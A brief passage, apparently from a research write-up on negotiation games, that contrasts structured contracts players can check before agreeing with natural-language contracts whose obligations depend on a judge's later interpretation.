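A player can check the exact squares or points in a structured contract before agreeing, but a contract in ordinary language binds it to the judge's later interpretation of the conversation, when it can no longer refuse. The judge was highly accurate in these games, but longer or vaguer agreements would make unexpected obligations more likely.
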